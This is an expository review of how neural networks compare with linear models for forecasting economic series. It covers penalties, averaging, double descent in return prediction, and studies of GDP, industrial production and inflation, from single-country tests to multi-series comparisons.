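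The fitted networks beat the AR(1) one step ahead by roughly 25 per cent on a measure of accuracy relative to the no-change forecast. That gain is modest, given that the networks used the correct formula and the series were chosen for being nonlinear. The forecasts were much worse twelve steps ahead. Many of the series jumped between two clusters of values, and one shock could put the forecast in the wrong cluster for several periods. Networks fitted to economic data can also produce implausible long-range forecasts, which some researchers filter out.

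### Noise and changing relationships

The simulated series had an advantage over any economic series because the rule behind them never changed. In the 1995 talk on industrial production, Moody listed four difficulties of macroeconomic forecasting: the lack of a reliable scientific model of the business cycle, a lot of noise, relationships that change over time, and nonlinearities.

Theory offers no reliable model and little guidance on which inputs or lags to use, so the forecaster has to choose them from the same short series. These series are also noisy. The noise comes partly from unmeasured influences and partly from the surveys behind the statistics, and it includes occasional extreme values. Moody estimated the signal-to-noise ratio of monthly industrial production growth at about 0.2, which means that even a perfect model could explain only about a sixth of the variation.

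Economies change over time, as do the official definitions of the series, and this makes the shortage of data worse. A longer training window reduces variance but introduces bias, because older data may describe an economy that no longer exists. Moody called this the noise/nonstationarity trade-off, and no window avoids both problems.

According to Moody, the nonlinear effects networks picked up in macroeconomic series tended to be mild, and noise and short samples favoured simpler models. Moody nevertheless reported large gains from networks. For growth in industrial production over twelve months, the network's mean squared error was 0.64 of the variance in the training period, against 1.20 for a linear regression with several inputs, 1.23 for an autoregression and 1.12 for a forecast equal to the training average. At one month, the network's lead over the regression was much smaller, 0.81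 against 0.87. Moody pruned the networks to remove unhelpful components but reported no such step for the regression in the published comparison. Some of the gap may therefore come from better control of variance, which a linear model could also have had.

### Penalties and averages

Advocates of networks have an answer to the weight count, which is that a penalty on large weights makes the nominal number misleading. Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction*, explain this with the "effective degrees of freedom" of a ridge regression:

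1 + Σⱼ dⱼ²/(dⱼ² + z)

The 1 is for the constant, z is the strength of the penalty, and dⱼ² is the variance of the j-th independent combination of the inputs. Each combination counts as one full coefficient when there is no penalty, and as half a coefficient when z equals its variance. A regression with 1,000 predictors and a penalty of a billion has about one effective degree of freedom, because its forecasts barely differ from the historical average, while one with 15 predictors and no penalty has 16. Economists who apply shrinkage to large data sets, including Chi and colleagues, rely on the same effect.

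Forecast error depends on both the strength and the form of the penalty. In Moody's twelve-month forecasts, the error was smallest at an intermediate penalty and rose when the penalty was weaker or stronger, whichever training window Moody used. For one-month forecasts, a penalty on the curvature of the fitted function gave a test error of 0.646, compared with 0.734 for the usual penalty on squared weights. Moody's group had chosen the strength of each of these two penalties on validation data.

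Averaging deals with the variation between random starts. Moody's group trained 1,000 networks, each with three hidden units, and compared their individual errors with those of 100 "committees" that averaged ten networks each. The committees' errors varied much less. If each of m networks has forecast variance v and the correlation between any two is ρ, the variance of their average is

v[ρ + (1 − ρ)/m]

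With a correlation of 0.6 between networks, averaging ten of them cuts the variance by 36 per cent, and averaging a million cuts it by only 40 per cent. Averaging does not remove the rest because all the networks were fitted to the same history and reflect the same chance events in it.

### More weights than observations

Since about 2019 statisticians have studied models with far more weights than observations, which can fit the training data perfectly and still forecast well. In a pattern called double descent, the error on new data first falls as the number of weights grows, then rises to a peak where the number of weights equals the number of observations, and then falls again. Past the peak, infinitely many sets of weights fit the training data perfectly, and the usual method picks the set with the smallest sum of squared weights. As the number of weights grows further, that set tends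 to produce less extreme forecasts.

In *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction*, Kelly, Malamud and Zhou (2024) argued that this applies to the US stock market and that simple models severely understate how predictable returns are. Their model resembles a network whose hidden units have random weights. They turned 15 predictors, such as the dividend–price ratio, into up to 12,000 random sine and cosine functions, and fitted only the λs. A formula gives the best λs in one step, which avoids local minima. Even with 12-month training windows, an investment strategy based on the forecasts did well out of sample.

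Nagel (2025), in *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction*, showed that with 12 observations, such a model's forecast is a weighted average of the 12 past returns. The largest weights go to the months when the predictors were most like today's, which are usually the most recent months because most of the predictors change slowly. Trading on the forecast therefore amounts to betting that recent returns will continue, with smaller bets when the predictors have been volatile. This strategy happened to be profitable in the historical data. When Nagel altered the returns so that they tended to reverse, the strategy still followed recent returns and lost money. This is strong evidence that the model had not learned the pattern from its training data, at least with 12-month windows. Nagel notes that with decades of data, the same method could draw on similar conditions in the more distant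 past.

Heavy penalties lead to a similarly simple forecast. Elmore and Strauss (2025) found in *Is Complexity Virtuous?* that the heavily penalised forecasts had a 97.5 per cent correlation with the average return over the previous 12 months. Guo and colleagues found double descent with windows of 12, 60 and 120 months, but the historical average was always more accurate than the unpenalised model. They proved that if the predictors contain no information, the best penalty is infinite, which turns the model into the historical average. A falling error beyond the peak may therefore mean only that the model is harming the forecast less.

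Kelly and Malamud (2025), in *Understanding The Virtue of Complexity*, replied that the criticisms have little bearing on the original theory or findings, and drew their own distinction between nominal and effective complexity. Chen, Kelly and Malamud (2025), in *Limits To (Machine) Learning*, went further and argued that poor forecasts can hide a good deal of predictability. They derived a lower bound:

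true R² ≥ (R² out of sample + L)/(1 + L)

R² is the share of variation explained, and it is negative when the forecasts are worse than a fixed benchmark, here a forecast of zero. For a forecast that is a weighted sum of past outcomes, L is the average sum of the squared weights, so it measures how much past noise enters the forecast. If L is 0.5 and the measured R² is −0.1, the true R² is at least 0.27. The researchers estimate by this method that at least 20 per cent of the variation in market returns is predictable in principle, although their own forecasts had a negative R².

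The bound assumes that the noise has constant variance, whereas stock markets alternate between calm and turbulent periods. Even if the bound is right, a forecaster cannot use predictability that the available data are too short to reveal. The bound has had one success closer to macroeconomics, for the part of the Treasury bill rate that an AR(1) does not explain. The bound there was 10 per cent, and the best nonlinear model reached it out of sample.

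Laguerre (2026), in *Is sophistication a panacea?*, derives the conditions under which models of this kind can beat a forecast of zero. They cannot do so if the penalty is below a certain level, however strong the signal. Above that level, they need a minimum ratio of signal to noise, which is higher if the relationship changes after the model is fitted. If the signal weakens in the test period, more random features increase the resulting loss of accuracy. Large models can still be useful, since Laguerre also found that a trading strategy that used the theory to set the penalty was profitable.

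GDP growth and unemployment are easier to forecast than share returns, and the historical average is a much weaker benchmark for them, especially for unemployment, which changes slowly. A macroeconomic forecaster can penalise only the hidden units and leave the direct links from inputs to output unpenalised. As the penalty grows, the network shrinks towards the linear benchmark instead of the historical average.

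## Comparisons on one country or one variable

Theory does not settle whether the nonlinear part of an economic relationship is large enough to improve forecasts when it has to be estimated from a few dozen quarters of data. In the 1990s and early 2000s, economists mostly tested this one series at a time. They fitted a network and one or more linear benchmarks to the history of a single variable, such as Canadian GDP growth or US inflation, and compared the forecast errors over a later period.

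### Canadian GDP growth, worked through

Gonzalez published enough detail for a reader to repeat the calculation. He started from a linear regression for quarterly growth that Robert Lamy had built at Canada's Department of Finance. The regression has six economic inputs and four dummy variables. Each dummy equals 1 in one quarter and 0 in every other, so its weight can absorb whatever was unusual about that quarter. Gonzalez gave the network the same ten inputs.

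Each input in this network has three weights, one for each of the two hidden units and one for its direct link to the output. These make up 30 of the network's 35 weights. Fitting the network from 800 random starts took about 25 hours on a personal computer of the time.

The table shows what each input contributed to the forecast for the second quarter of 1998, when all four dummies were zero. Each entry is the input's value multiplied by its weight. Small discrepancies in the totals come from rounding.

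| Input | Value | Linear regression | Network's direct links | First hidden unit's sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 | −1.695 | −0.081 | −0.401 |
| Growth of leading indicators, one quarter earlier | 0.66 | 0.050 | 0.055 | −0.038 |
| Employment growth, same quarter | 0.67 | 0.204 | 0.224 | 0.196 |
| Employment growth, one quarter earlier | 0.75 | 0.188 | 0.563 | −0.155 |
| Consumer confidence, same quarter | 1.1497 | 2.184 | 0.390 | 0.632 |
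| Change in real long-term interest rate, nine quarters earlier | 1.13 | −0.198 | −1.206 | 0.852 |
| Change in federal budget balance (share of GDP), three quarters earlier | 0.84 | −0.269 | −0.545 | 0.247 |
| Total | | 0.464 | −0.599 | 1.332 |

The regression's forecast is its column total, 0.46 per cent. In the network, the first hidden unit's sum of 1.332 becomes a contribution of 1.261, and the second hidden unit contributes −0.365. Adding both contributions to −0.599 gives a forecast of 0.30 per cent, which is further from the actual 0.44 per cent than the regression's forecast.

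The interest rate row shows how much the effect of the same variable can differ between the two models. Real long-term rates had risen by 1.13 percentage points nine quarters earlier, which lowers the regression's forecast by 0.20. In the network, the direct link lowers the forecast by 1.21, but the same rise also increases the first hidden unit's output from 0.45 to 0.87, which adds back 0.61. Because interest rates affect the forecast through both paths, no single weight in such a model measures their effect.

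Gonzalez therefore varied one input at a time, holding the others at their averages, and plotted the forecast. For consumer confidence the plot was almost a straight line. For the interest rate it was nearly flat for changes of less than about one point in either direction and sloped downwards outside that range. Gonzalez noted that some economic theories predict this, because households and firms may ignore small changes in rates. However, the finding comes from one network out of 800, fitted to 62 quarters. Faraway and Chatfield's experience with the airline data suggests that different starting weights could have produced a different curve with nearly the same fit.

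Over the ten test quarters, the network's mean absolute error was 0.224 percentage points, against 0.291 for the regression. Gonzalez reports error reductions of 20 to 40 per cent, depending on the measure, with the 40 per cent referring to mean squared error. The network's root mean squared error was 0.28 points, 23 per cent lower than the regression's 0.36.

Ten quarters are too few to rule out luck. The Diebold–Mariano test gave a p-value of 0.24 for squared errors and 0.28 for absolute errors, where the p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the two models were equally accurate. Economists usually want a value below 0.05 or 0.10. A sign test, which counts only how many quarters each model forecast more accurately, gave 0.75 because the split was six to four. The only p-values below 0.10 in Gonzalez's tests came from the 62 quarters used to fit the models, where a model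 with more weights has an advantage. With the same average gap and variability, about 28 quarters, or seven years, would have been needed for the Diebold–Mariano test to give a p-value of 0.05.

The chosen network's mean absolute error was 0.118 on the ten validation quarters, about half its error on the test quarters. It was selected from 800 networks because it performed best on those ten quarters, and much of its advantage did not last, which shows how large a part luck can play in such a selection.

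Gonzalez attributed any gap in accuracy solely to the estimation procedure because the two models had the same inputs and fitting period, but the network also used later data. The regression's coefficients were estimated on data up to mid-1993, while the network's weights also depended on the validation quarters up to the end of 1995, through early stopping and the choice among starts. Refitting the regression on all 72 quarters would have made the comparison fairer.

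Lamy's regression uses employment growth and consumer confidence from the same quarter whose growth the models forecast, which makes the exercise easier than real forecasting. A forecaster could make this "one-quarter-ahead" forecast only when the quarter was over or nearly over. Both models have this advantage, so it does not favour the network, but neither model's error indicates how well it would predict next quarter's growth from today's data.

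The other feature is the dummies, which mark two quarters in 1980–81, one in 1986 and one in 1991. No one can set a dummy for a future outlier, so the dummies improve the fit to past data without helping to forecast new outliers. They also account for 12 of the network's 35 weights. Since nonlinearity would be easiest to see in unusual quarters, the dummies may have removed some of what a network could have learned.

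Gonzalez used only two hidden units in the network to keep the example simple. He recommends networks as a complement to linear regression, partly for practical reasons. A forecaster can try a new set of inputs in a regression instantly, while each new set for a network requires hundreds of searches, so it makes sense to choose the inputs with the regression first.

### Interest rates, money and the Canadian business cycle

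Tkacz and Hu had a longer test period and used only inputs that a forecaster would have had in advance. These included the yield spread (the long-term interest rate minus the short-term one), the real rate on 90-day commercial paper, and the inflation-adjusted growth of the money supply. After an extensive search, they kept five linear models for one-quarter growth and five for four-quarter growth. They then gave each model's inputs to a network with two hidden units.

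The forecasts ran from 1985 to early 1998. Tkacz and Hu refitted the linear models every quarter. They used two versions of each network, one fitted only once, on data from 1968 to early 1985, and one refitted every four quarters for the short horizon and every seven for the long one. The table gives RMSEs in percentage points for some of the models. The quarterly growth rates appear to be annualised, which is why these errors are much larger than Gonzalez's.

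| Horizon and inputs | Linear model | Network fitted once | Network refitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter: yield spread | 2.93 | 3.18 | 2.78 |
| One quarter: yield spread, short rate | 2.61 | 2.64 | 2.46 |
| Four quarters: yield spread | 2.46 | 2.35 | 2.10 |
| Four quarters: yield spread, short rate | 2.04 | 1.71 | 1.65 |
| Four quarters: yield spread, short rate, M2 growth | 1.90 | 1.62 | 1.58 |

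At a one-quarter horizon, four of the five networks that Tkacz and Hu fitted only once did worse than their linear counterparts, and refitting produced an average gain of about 5 per cent, which was not statistically significant. At four quarters, the best two networks had errors 15 to 19 per cent below those of the linear models, an improvement that Tkacz and Hu report as significant. Even the networks with weights from 1985 had much lower errors than linear models that were updated with new data.

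In the network whose only input is the yield spread, predicted growth falls steeply as the spread turns negative, which usually means that monetary policy is tight, and rises only gently as the spread becomes more positive. Friedman's argument about monetary policy implies this asymmetry. A straight line fitted to the same data predicts too much growth when the spread is wide.

Most of the gain seems to have come from this. From 1991 onwards the best linear model often forecast growth 0.5 to 1 point too high, while in the troughs all the models gave nearly the same forecasts. The evidence for the curve is weaker than 49 year-ahead forecasts would suggest, because the forecasts overlap, they cover about one and a half business cycles by Tkacz and Hu's count, and much of the improvement came in the 1990s. If Canadian growth was lower in that decade for some other reason, a model that forecast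 less growth at wide spreads would have looked better whether or not the curve was real.

The networks did not forecast direction better than the linear model. With the best set of inputs, the linear model got the direction of year-ahead growth wrong in 32 per cent of cases, and the refitted network got it wrong in 36 per cent.

Tkacz and Hu did not use a validation set because thirty years of quarterly data was too little to split into training, validation and test sets. They still had to decide when to stop each search, and they reported results for the best stopping rule they had found. They do not say how they ranked the rules. If they ranked them by accuracy in the forecast period, some of the networks' lead came from choosing the rule with hindsight.

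Tkacz's later article, *Neural network forecasting of Canadian GDP growth* (2001), confirms the contrast between the horizons, with significantly lower errors for year-over-year growth and less notable gains for quarterly growth. It also reports that the networks could not outperform a naive no-change forecast. The 1999 paper did not show this. It reported a Theil's U of 0.53 for the best network, but calculated the statistic by dividing the RMSE by the root mean square of actual growth. This compares the network with a forecast of zero growth, which is easy to beat in an economy that grows in most years. A significant gain over a linear model is of little use to a central bank if neither model can beat a forecast that requires no estimation.

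### Production and consumer spending

Moody, Levin and Rehfuss (1993), in *Predicting the U.S. Index of Industrial Production*, reported some of the largest gains of the period. They used the same training and test periods as Moody's later comparisons, split at the start of 1980. They started from six monthly series: the index of leading indicators, housing starts, the money supply, share prices and two interest rate variables. Applying five filters to each series produced 30 possible inputs. The two linear rivals were a regression on four to six of these inputs, chosen by a stepwise procedure, and an AR(14) on past production growth. One type of network used early stopping, and the other removed unhelpful weights after training.

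The errors in the table are mean squared errors divided by the variance of growth in the test period. A forecaster who knew the test period's average growth in advance and forecast it every month would get a value of 1.

| Model | 1 month | 2 months | 3 months | 6 months | 9 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network, early stopping | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| Network, pruned after training | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.73 |
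| Linear regression | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.96 | 1.38 | 1.38 | 1.20 |
| AR(14) | 0.90 | 0.97 | 1.07 | 1.07 | 0.96 | 1.23 |
| Training average | 1.04 | 1.07 | 1.09 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.12 |

Both networks were more accurate than every other method at every horizon, and the first type's lead grew with the horizon. At horizons of six months or more, the linear regression was less accurate than a constant forecast of the average growth from 1950 to 1979. Moody and colleagues listed nonlinearity, poor extrapolation and spurious regression as possible reasons, and thought nonlinearity was the likely one because the networks had succeeded. But a regression that is less accurate than a constant forecast has probably overfitted, and the networks were better protected against overfitting.

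The two types of network also differ by 0.23 at both six and nine months, more than either network's lead over the regression at one month, so how the researchers controlled the weights evidently mattered a great deal. Moody and colleagues call the results preliminary and report no significance test, and for twelve-month growth the test period contains only about ten separate years. They also do not say which data vintage they used, which matters for the index of leading indicators because the government had rebuilt that index after it missed a recession.

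In *A Neural Network Forecast of Economic Growth and Recession* (1998), Fu forecast quarterly US GDP and found networks generally more accurate than linear regressions. Gonzalez puts the reduction in the sum of squared errors at 10 to 20 per cent, or 5 to 11 per cent in RMSE. Fu's networks improved significantly when they also used monthly figures that arrived during the quarter, but this extra information would probably help a linear model too.

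British consumer spending slowed sharply in the late 1980s, and forecasters struggled to predict the slowdown. Econometricians later offered four competing explanations, each with its own equation and variables. In *Forecasting consumers' expenditure* (1996), Keith Church and Stephen Curram re-estimated the four equations, then fitted neural networks to the same data to see whether a more flexible formula could extract more from it.

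The networks tracked the slowdown as well as the four equations did, but no better. They worked despite the small number of observations, so overfitting does not seem to explain the tie. Church and Curram concluded that the outcome depends on how well forecasters choose the explanatory variables, whichever kind of model they use. The test was demanding in one respect, because the economists who wrote the equations already knew about the slowdown and had chosen their variables to account for it.

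Heravi, Osborn and Birchenhall (2004), in *Linear versus neural network forecasts for European industrial production series*, studied one variable, industrial production, in 24 sectors in Britain, Germany and France. The monthly data started between 1978 and 1986, depending on the country, and ended in 1995, with the last two years reserved for testing. They fitted a separate linear autoregression and a separate network for each forecast horizon, so twelve-month forecasts did not have to be built from twelve one-month steps.

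The linear model had the lower RMSE at horizons up to twelve months, but the network was better at predicting whether production would rise or fall up to six months ahead. Tkacz and Hu's networks, by contrast, had smaller errors but were no better at predicting direction. Based on the same literature, a central bank that cares about turning points could therefore choose a different model from one that cares about the size of the error.

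Heravi and colleagues also separated the series that showed signs of nonlinearity from the rest. If networks forecast better because they capture nonlinear relationships, they should do relatively better on the nonlinear series, but Heravi and colleagues found no evidence that they did. A statistical test may detect a nonlinearity over the whole sample even when it is too weak, or too confined to a few episodes, to improve forecasts over the next two years.

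### Inflation

Saeed Moshiri compared networks with four econometric models of inflation, first in a doctoral thesis and then with Norman Cameron in *Neural network versus econometric models in forecasting inflation* (2000). The models were an equation derived from economic theory, an ARIMA model (an autoregression that can also use past forecast errors and work with changes in the series), a VAR, and a Bayesian VAR, which pulls the weights towards values chosen in advance. For each model, Moshiri and Cameron built a network with the same variables and compared the two models' forecasts one, three and twelve months ahead.

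The networks forecast as well as all four models and outperformed them in some cases. However, four rival models, three horizons and two measures of error make 24 comparisons, and a network no better than its rivals would be expected to do better in some of them. The thesis *Forecasting inflation using econometric and artificial neural network models* (Moshiri, 1997) had reached the same conclusion with an ordinary network, a recurrent network and a radial basis function network, whose hidden units respond most strongly when the inputs are close to a particular set of values.

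Nakamura (2005), in *Inflation forecasting using a neural network*, found that neural networks beat autoregressions on average when forecasting US inflation one and two quarters ahead. Nakamura attributed much of this to keeping the network simple and to using estimation methods from the neural-network literature.

Binner, Elger and colleagues made an unusually direct check of this result in *Predictable non-linearities in U.S. inflation*, extending the experiment with data that Nakamura shared. The series is quarterly inflation in the GDP deflator, a price index for everything that GDP covers, from 1960 to early 2003. They kept the last 100 quarters for the test, ten times as many as Gonzalez had.

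The network was recurrent, with ten hidden units. Each hidden unit received the previous quarter's values of all ten, which alone requires 100 weights. Only 73 quarters of data preceded the test period, so avoiding overfitting depended heavily on early stopping. The benchmarks were autoregressions with one to eight lags. The table shows the network's mean squared error as a percentage of the autoregression's for some of the lag lengths.

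| Rival | 1 quarter | 2 quarters | 3 quarters | 4 quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AR(1) | 87 | 76 | 81 | 89 |
| AR(2) | 93 | 86 | 94 | 103 |
| AR(4) | 96 | 91 | 105 | 121 |
| AR(5) | 100 | 95 | 109 | 124 |
| AR(6) | 94 | 95 | 111 | 127 |
| AR(8) | 85 | 89 | 102 | 116 |

The network's forecasts one and two quarters ahead were more accurate than those of all eight autoregressions, and 7 of the 16 differences were significant by the Diebold–Mariano test. At one quarter, the network was barely more accurate than the AR(5) but considerably more accurate than the AR(1) and AR(8). At four quarters, it was less accurate than every autoregression with more than two lags, and four of these differences were significant.

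Binner and colleagues included another nonlinear model, a Markov-switching autoregression. It assumes that inflation moves between two states, each with its own constant and amount of noise, and estimates the probability of a switch. The model has only four more parameters than a plain autoregression. It did about as well as the network at the short horizons and beat both the network and the autoregressions at three and four quarters. So US inflation had some predictable nonlinearity, but it was simple enough to capture without a network.

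*Tools for non-linear time series forecasting in economics* (2004), by the same group, had reported a similar result for Britain. On monthly data from 1969 to 2003, a recurrent network and a regime-switching VAR performed about equally well, and both were significantly more accurate than a linear VAR. British inflation exceeded 20 per cent in the mid-1970s and was low and stable by the late 1990s. A single linear model fitted to the whole period has to average over these very different conditions, so it may have been easy for any model that could adapt to beat.

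McAdam and McNelis, in *Forecasting inflation with thick models and neural networks*, a European Central Bank working paper of 2004, dealt with the variation between networks by combining their forecasts. Their "thick" model drops the most extreme forecasts and averages the rest. The inputs came from the Phillips curve, which relates inflation to unemployment or spare capacity. For service prices in the euro area, the thick model beat the best linear models, both in a simulation of real-time forecasting and in tests on resampled data. For broader consumer and producer price indices in the United States, Japan and the euro area, it did well and sometimes beat the linear models. Averaging usually improves forecasts of any kind, so part of the gain may not come from nonlinearity.

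More recent single-variable studies of inflation use newer kinds of network, but their results are no more decisive. *Predicting Inflation with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2021) describes its networks' performance on US data as "competitive, but not outstanding", with the best results at long horizons and in uncertain times. *Enhancing Policy Insights* (2025) reports that recurrent networks consistently outperformed two other machine-learning methods, support vector regression and random forests, on euro-area inflation and its components, but this does not show whether they would also beat an autoregression.

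### Longer horizons, chance and the single series

Several of these studies report larger gains at longer horizons. Gonzalez suggested that this is because a straight line can approximate a curve well over a short distance but drifts away from it over a long one. Tkacz and Hu argued that growth over a year is much less erratic than growth over a quarter, and that monetary policy takes time to affect output, so the data contain more signal and less noise at the longer horizon.

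The next table puts three of the studies on a common scale by showing the percentage difference in RMSE between the best network and the best simple forecast at each horizon. A minus sign means the network was more accurate. Choosing the best of each after the results are known makes both look more accurate than a forecaster could have managed at the time.

| Study | Target | Shortest horizon | Longest horizon |
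|---|---|---|---|
| Tkacz and Hu | Canadian GDP growth | −6 (1 quarter) | −17 (4 quarters) |
| Moody and colleagues | US industrial production | −7 (1 month) | −24 (12 months) |
| Binner and colleagues | US inflation | 0 (1 quarter) | +13 (4 quarters) |

Inflation is an exception to this pattern, perhaps partly because of how the forecasts were designed. Tkacz and Hu, and Moody and colleagues, fitted a separate network for each horizon. Binner and colleagues fitted one network for the next quarter and fed its forecasts back in to reach the fourth, so its errors could build up. They offered a related explanation, that the usual way of fitting recurrent networks has trouble learning connections between distant periods. But even with separate models for each horizon, Heravi and colleagues found that the linear model had smaller errors a year ahead.

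The inputs differed as well. The long-horizon gains in forecasting output came from networks that used interest rates, money and other leading indicators, whereas the networks of Heravi and colleagues and of Binner and colleagues used only past values of the series being forecast. A network that doesn't receive the yield spread can't capture a nonlinear relationship between the spread and growth. According to Gonzalez, William Verkooijen (1996) also found networks slightly more accurate than linear regressions and the no-change forecast for the dollar–mark exchange rate, especially at horizons approaching three years. Gains in this group of studies therefore tend to be larger at longer horizons, but this pattern rests on few cases and may depend on the inputs.

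Fewer studies show that the gains are statistically significant. Tkacz and Hu found significant gains for year-ahead growth, and Binner's group found them for British inflation and for some short-horizon comparisons on US inflation. Gonzalez tested for significance and did not find it. Moody and colleagues wrote that their networks "significantly" outperformed the linear models, but reported no significance test. A lack of significance does not prove that a network is useless, because the data may be insufficient to tell a real gain from chance. With ten quarters, even a 23 per cent reduction in the RMSE is not significant.

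Additional forecasts of the same series add less evidence than their number suggests, because they cover the same events. Gonzalez's ten test quarters, from 1996 to mid-1998, contain no recession, so they could not show how the network performs when growth collapses. They also fall almost entirely within Tkacz and Hu's test period. Networks did somewhat better in both Canadian studies, but the two results are not independent confirmations because they are partly based on the same few years of steady growth.

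A study of one series also can't show whether the choice of series affected the result. If networks and linear models were equally accurate on average, networks would still do better on about half of all series, and if researchers were more likely to write up those results, most published studies would favour networks. Gonzalez counted more studies in favour of networks than against them, and named Church and Curram's as the only reliable one that found no advantage. But such a count gives a paper on one series the same weight as Stock and Watson's comparison on 215, which Gonzalez discounted partly because it appeared to use no early stopping.

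## Comparisons across many economic series, and forecasting competitions

Comparing models on many series leaves a researcher little freedom to pick a flattering case. The researcher decides in advance how many past values each model may use, how the software chooses the hidden units, which months to forecast and how to measure the error. The software applies the same rules to every series, and the results include the series on which the network did badly.

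More series also make it easier to tell skill from luck. If a network and a linear model are equally likely to be the more accurate on any one series, the network will still win on at least 7 of 9 series about 9 per cent of the time, and on at least 8 of 9 about 2 per cent of the time. It needs 8 wins to pass a test at the 5 per cent level. With 215 series, about 120 wins (56 per cent) are enough. This calculation treats the series as independent, but production, employment and orders all fall together in a recession, so 215 series provide much less evidence than 215 independent ones would.

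The disadvantage of uniform rules is that nobody looks closely at each network. Kock and Teräsvirta (2011) write in *Forecasting Macroeconomic Variables using Neural Network Models* that the usual search for a network's weights needs "tender loving care", which is impractical for a large number of series. Networks may therefore perform poorly on average because they were poorly fitted.

### Nine US series in real time

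Swanson and White designed their test on nine US series to separate two possible advantages of a neural network, which can choose its inputs afresh as data arrive and can fit nonlinear relationships. They called a model adaptive if the software chose its inputs again every quarter. They compared an adaptive network, with up to five hidden units, against adaptive linear models and linear models with fixed inputs.

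The software made its choices by the Schwarz criterion, a form of the Bayesian information criterion:

log s² + p log(n)/n

Here s² is the average squared error on the data used for fitting, p is the number of weights and n is the number of quarters. With 76 quarters, each extra weight adds 0.057 to the score, so it is worth including only if it cuts the average squared error by about 5.5 per cent.

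Swanson and White concluded that adaptive linear models often outperformed the others and that explicit nonlinearity played a minor role. In 18 comparisons, covering nine series at two horizons, the neural network had the smallest mean squared error in only two, both for net exports, while the no-change forecast had the smallest in five. The network predicted direction best in three comparisons, all at the one-year horizon.

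The network nevertheless had the best average Schwarz score in every case. This was almost inevitable, because the software started from the linear model and kept a hidden unit only if it improved the score. So although the Schwarz criterion penalizes extra weights heavily, it was a poor guide to which model would forecast best.

Swanson and White also compared the models with the median forecast from the Survey of Professional Forecasters. Participants answered around the middle of a quarter and could use revised data and anything else they knew, while each model used only first-published figures for at most three series. Even so, the survey did not have the smallest mean squared error for any of the nine series at one quarter ahead. At one year, only the adaptive models beat the survey across the nine series combined, and only at the 10 per cent significance level. These results support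 simple, frequently updated models but offer little support for using hidden units.

### Forty-nine methods on 215 series

*A Comparison of Linear and Nonlinear Univariate Models* covered far more of the economy. Stock and Watson used monthly US data from 1959 to 1996 to forecast one, six and twelve months ahead, refitting every model with each new month of data. Fifteen of their 49 methods were networks. Others were smooth transition autoregressions, which shift gradually from one set of weights to another as, for example, the latest value of the series rises. Every method used only the past values of the series it was forecasting.

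On average, the networks were less accurate than an AR(4). The best single method was an autoregression that modeled either the level of the series or its changes, depending on a unit-root test. In rankings that also included combined forecasts, the best network ranked about tenth. At horizons longer than one month, the best linear models were more accurate than any of the networks.

Results differed widely between types of series, which the averages do not show. Watson (2005), in *Commentary*, reported how often nonlinear models outperformed linear ones in the same experiment. The table shows 10 of the 13 categories.

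| Type of series | Number of series | Nonlinear better (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | 21 | 95 |
| Orders | 14 | 93 |
| Production | 24 | 79 |
| Employment | 29 | 79 |
| Inventories | 10 | 70 |
| Interest rates | 11 | 55 |
| Producer prices | 16 | 50 |
| Money and credit | 21 | 43 |
| Consumer prices | 15 | 37 |
| Consumption | 5 | 20 |

Across all 13 categories, Watson's percentages imply that nonlinear models did better on about 64 per cent of the series. Linear models still had the better average, which can happen if nonlinear models are slightly more accurate on most series but very inaccurate on a few. Watson's figures combine networks with smooth transition models, so they do not show how much of the success is due to networks. Watson's answer to whether nonlinear models forecast better was "a cautious maybe".

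Watson also gave a reason why linear models do so well on series with obvious booms and recessions. At the start of a course, Watson would show students a chart of US GDP beside charts supposedly of three unnamed countries and ask them to identify the countries. Foreign students often recognised the business cycles, but Watson had produced the three charts with random numbers and a linear AR(2) with weights that matched US data. An economy can therefore appear to switch between expansion and recession even if its underlying relationships are entirely linear.

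### Pooling the forecasts

Stock and Watson got their best results by pooling, or averaging, the forecasts of several models. For forecasts one month ahead, the pool of all the nonlinear models was among the five most accurate methods in just over half of their comparisons, more often than any other method. At six and twelve months the share was about a third, and a pool of the linear models did about as well. The nonlinear models together therefore seem to have captured some useful information, but no single one did so reliably.

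Marcellino (2002), in *Forecasting EMU Macroeconomic Variables*, compared several ways of pooling on 15 quarterly series for the euro area. In the main method, the weight on model m depends on its past mean squared error (MSE):

weight on m = (1/MSEₘ)ʷ / Σⱼ (1/MSEⱼ)ʷ

With w = 0, every model gets the same weight. If one of two models has twice the mean squared error of the other, the better model gets a weight of two-thirds with w = 1 and 97 per cent with w = 5. Marcellino also tried the median of all the forecasts, and a rule that used whichever model had been most accurate over the previous three years.

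Among the weighting schemes, equal weights did best. An equally weighted pool ranked third of 74 models and pools at one and two quarters ahead, and fourth at four quarters. Choosing the model that had forecast best over the previous three years never ranked in the top ten, so recent success was evidently a poor guide to a model's next forecast.

*Forecast Pooling for European Macroeconomic Variables* (Marcellino, 2004) is a larger study, using about 500 series from the countries of the monetary union. Pooled forecasts again did well on average, but single nonlinear models beat them for several series. Pooling is attractive mainly because a forecaster does not know in advance which nonlinear model will do well on a given series.

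### Whether the networks were badly fitted

Gonzalez distrusted Stock and Watson's results for neural networks because they apparently did not use early stopping and because they began the search for weights from too few starting points. Gonzalez tried 800 starting points for a single network, but doing this for every fit would have taken Stock and Watson far too long, since they refitted fifteen networks every month on 215 series.

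Marcellino's work on the euro area is open to the same objection, because Marcellino fitted the networks with an algorithm that Stock and Watson had developed. The networks forecast poorly there too. The 58 single models included 15 networks, each with no more than three hidden units in its first layer. Marcellino ranked the models by average error at three horizons, using five measures of error, which gives 15 rankings. A network reached the top ten in only one of them, in ninth place.

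The networks look better on individual series, partly because there were many of them. Some network had the lowest mean squared error for 3 of the 15 series at one quarter ahead, 4 at two quarters and 6 at four quarters. Networks made up 15 of the 58 models, so they would have come first on about four series if every model had had the same chance. The network that came first most often was among the 20 most accurate models for only four series at each horizon, while the corresponding autoregression was among them for 8 to 11.

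*Instability and non-linearity in the EMU* (Marcellino, 2002), a companion study of about 500 series, found that linear models worked well for about 35 per cent of the series, models with gradually changing weights for another 35 per cent, and nonlinear models for the remaining 30 per cent. In both studies, the networks' occasional successes did not show in the averages because the networks were so inaccurate on other series.

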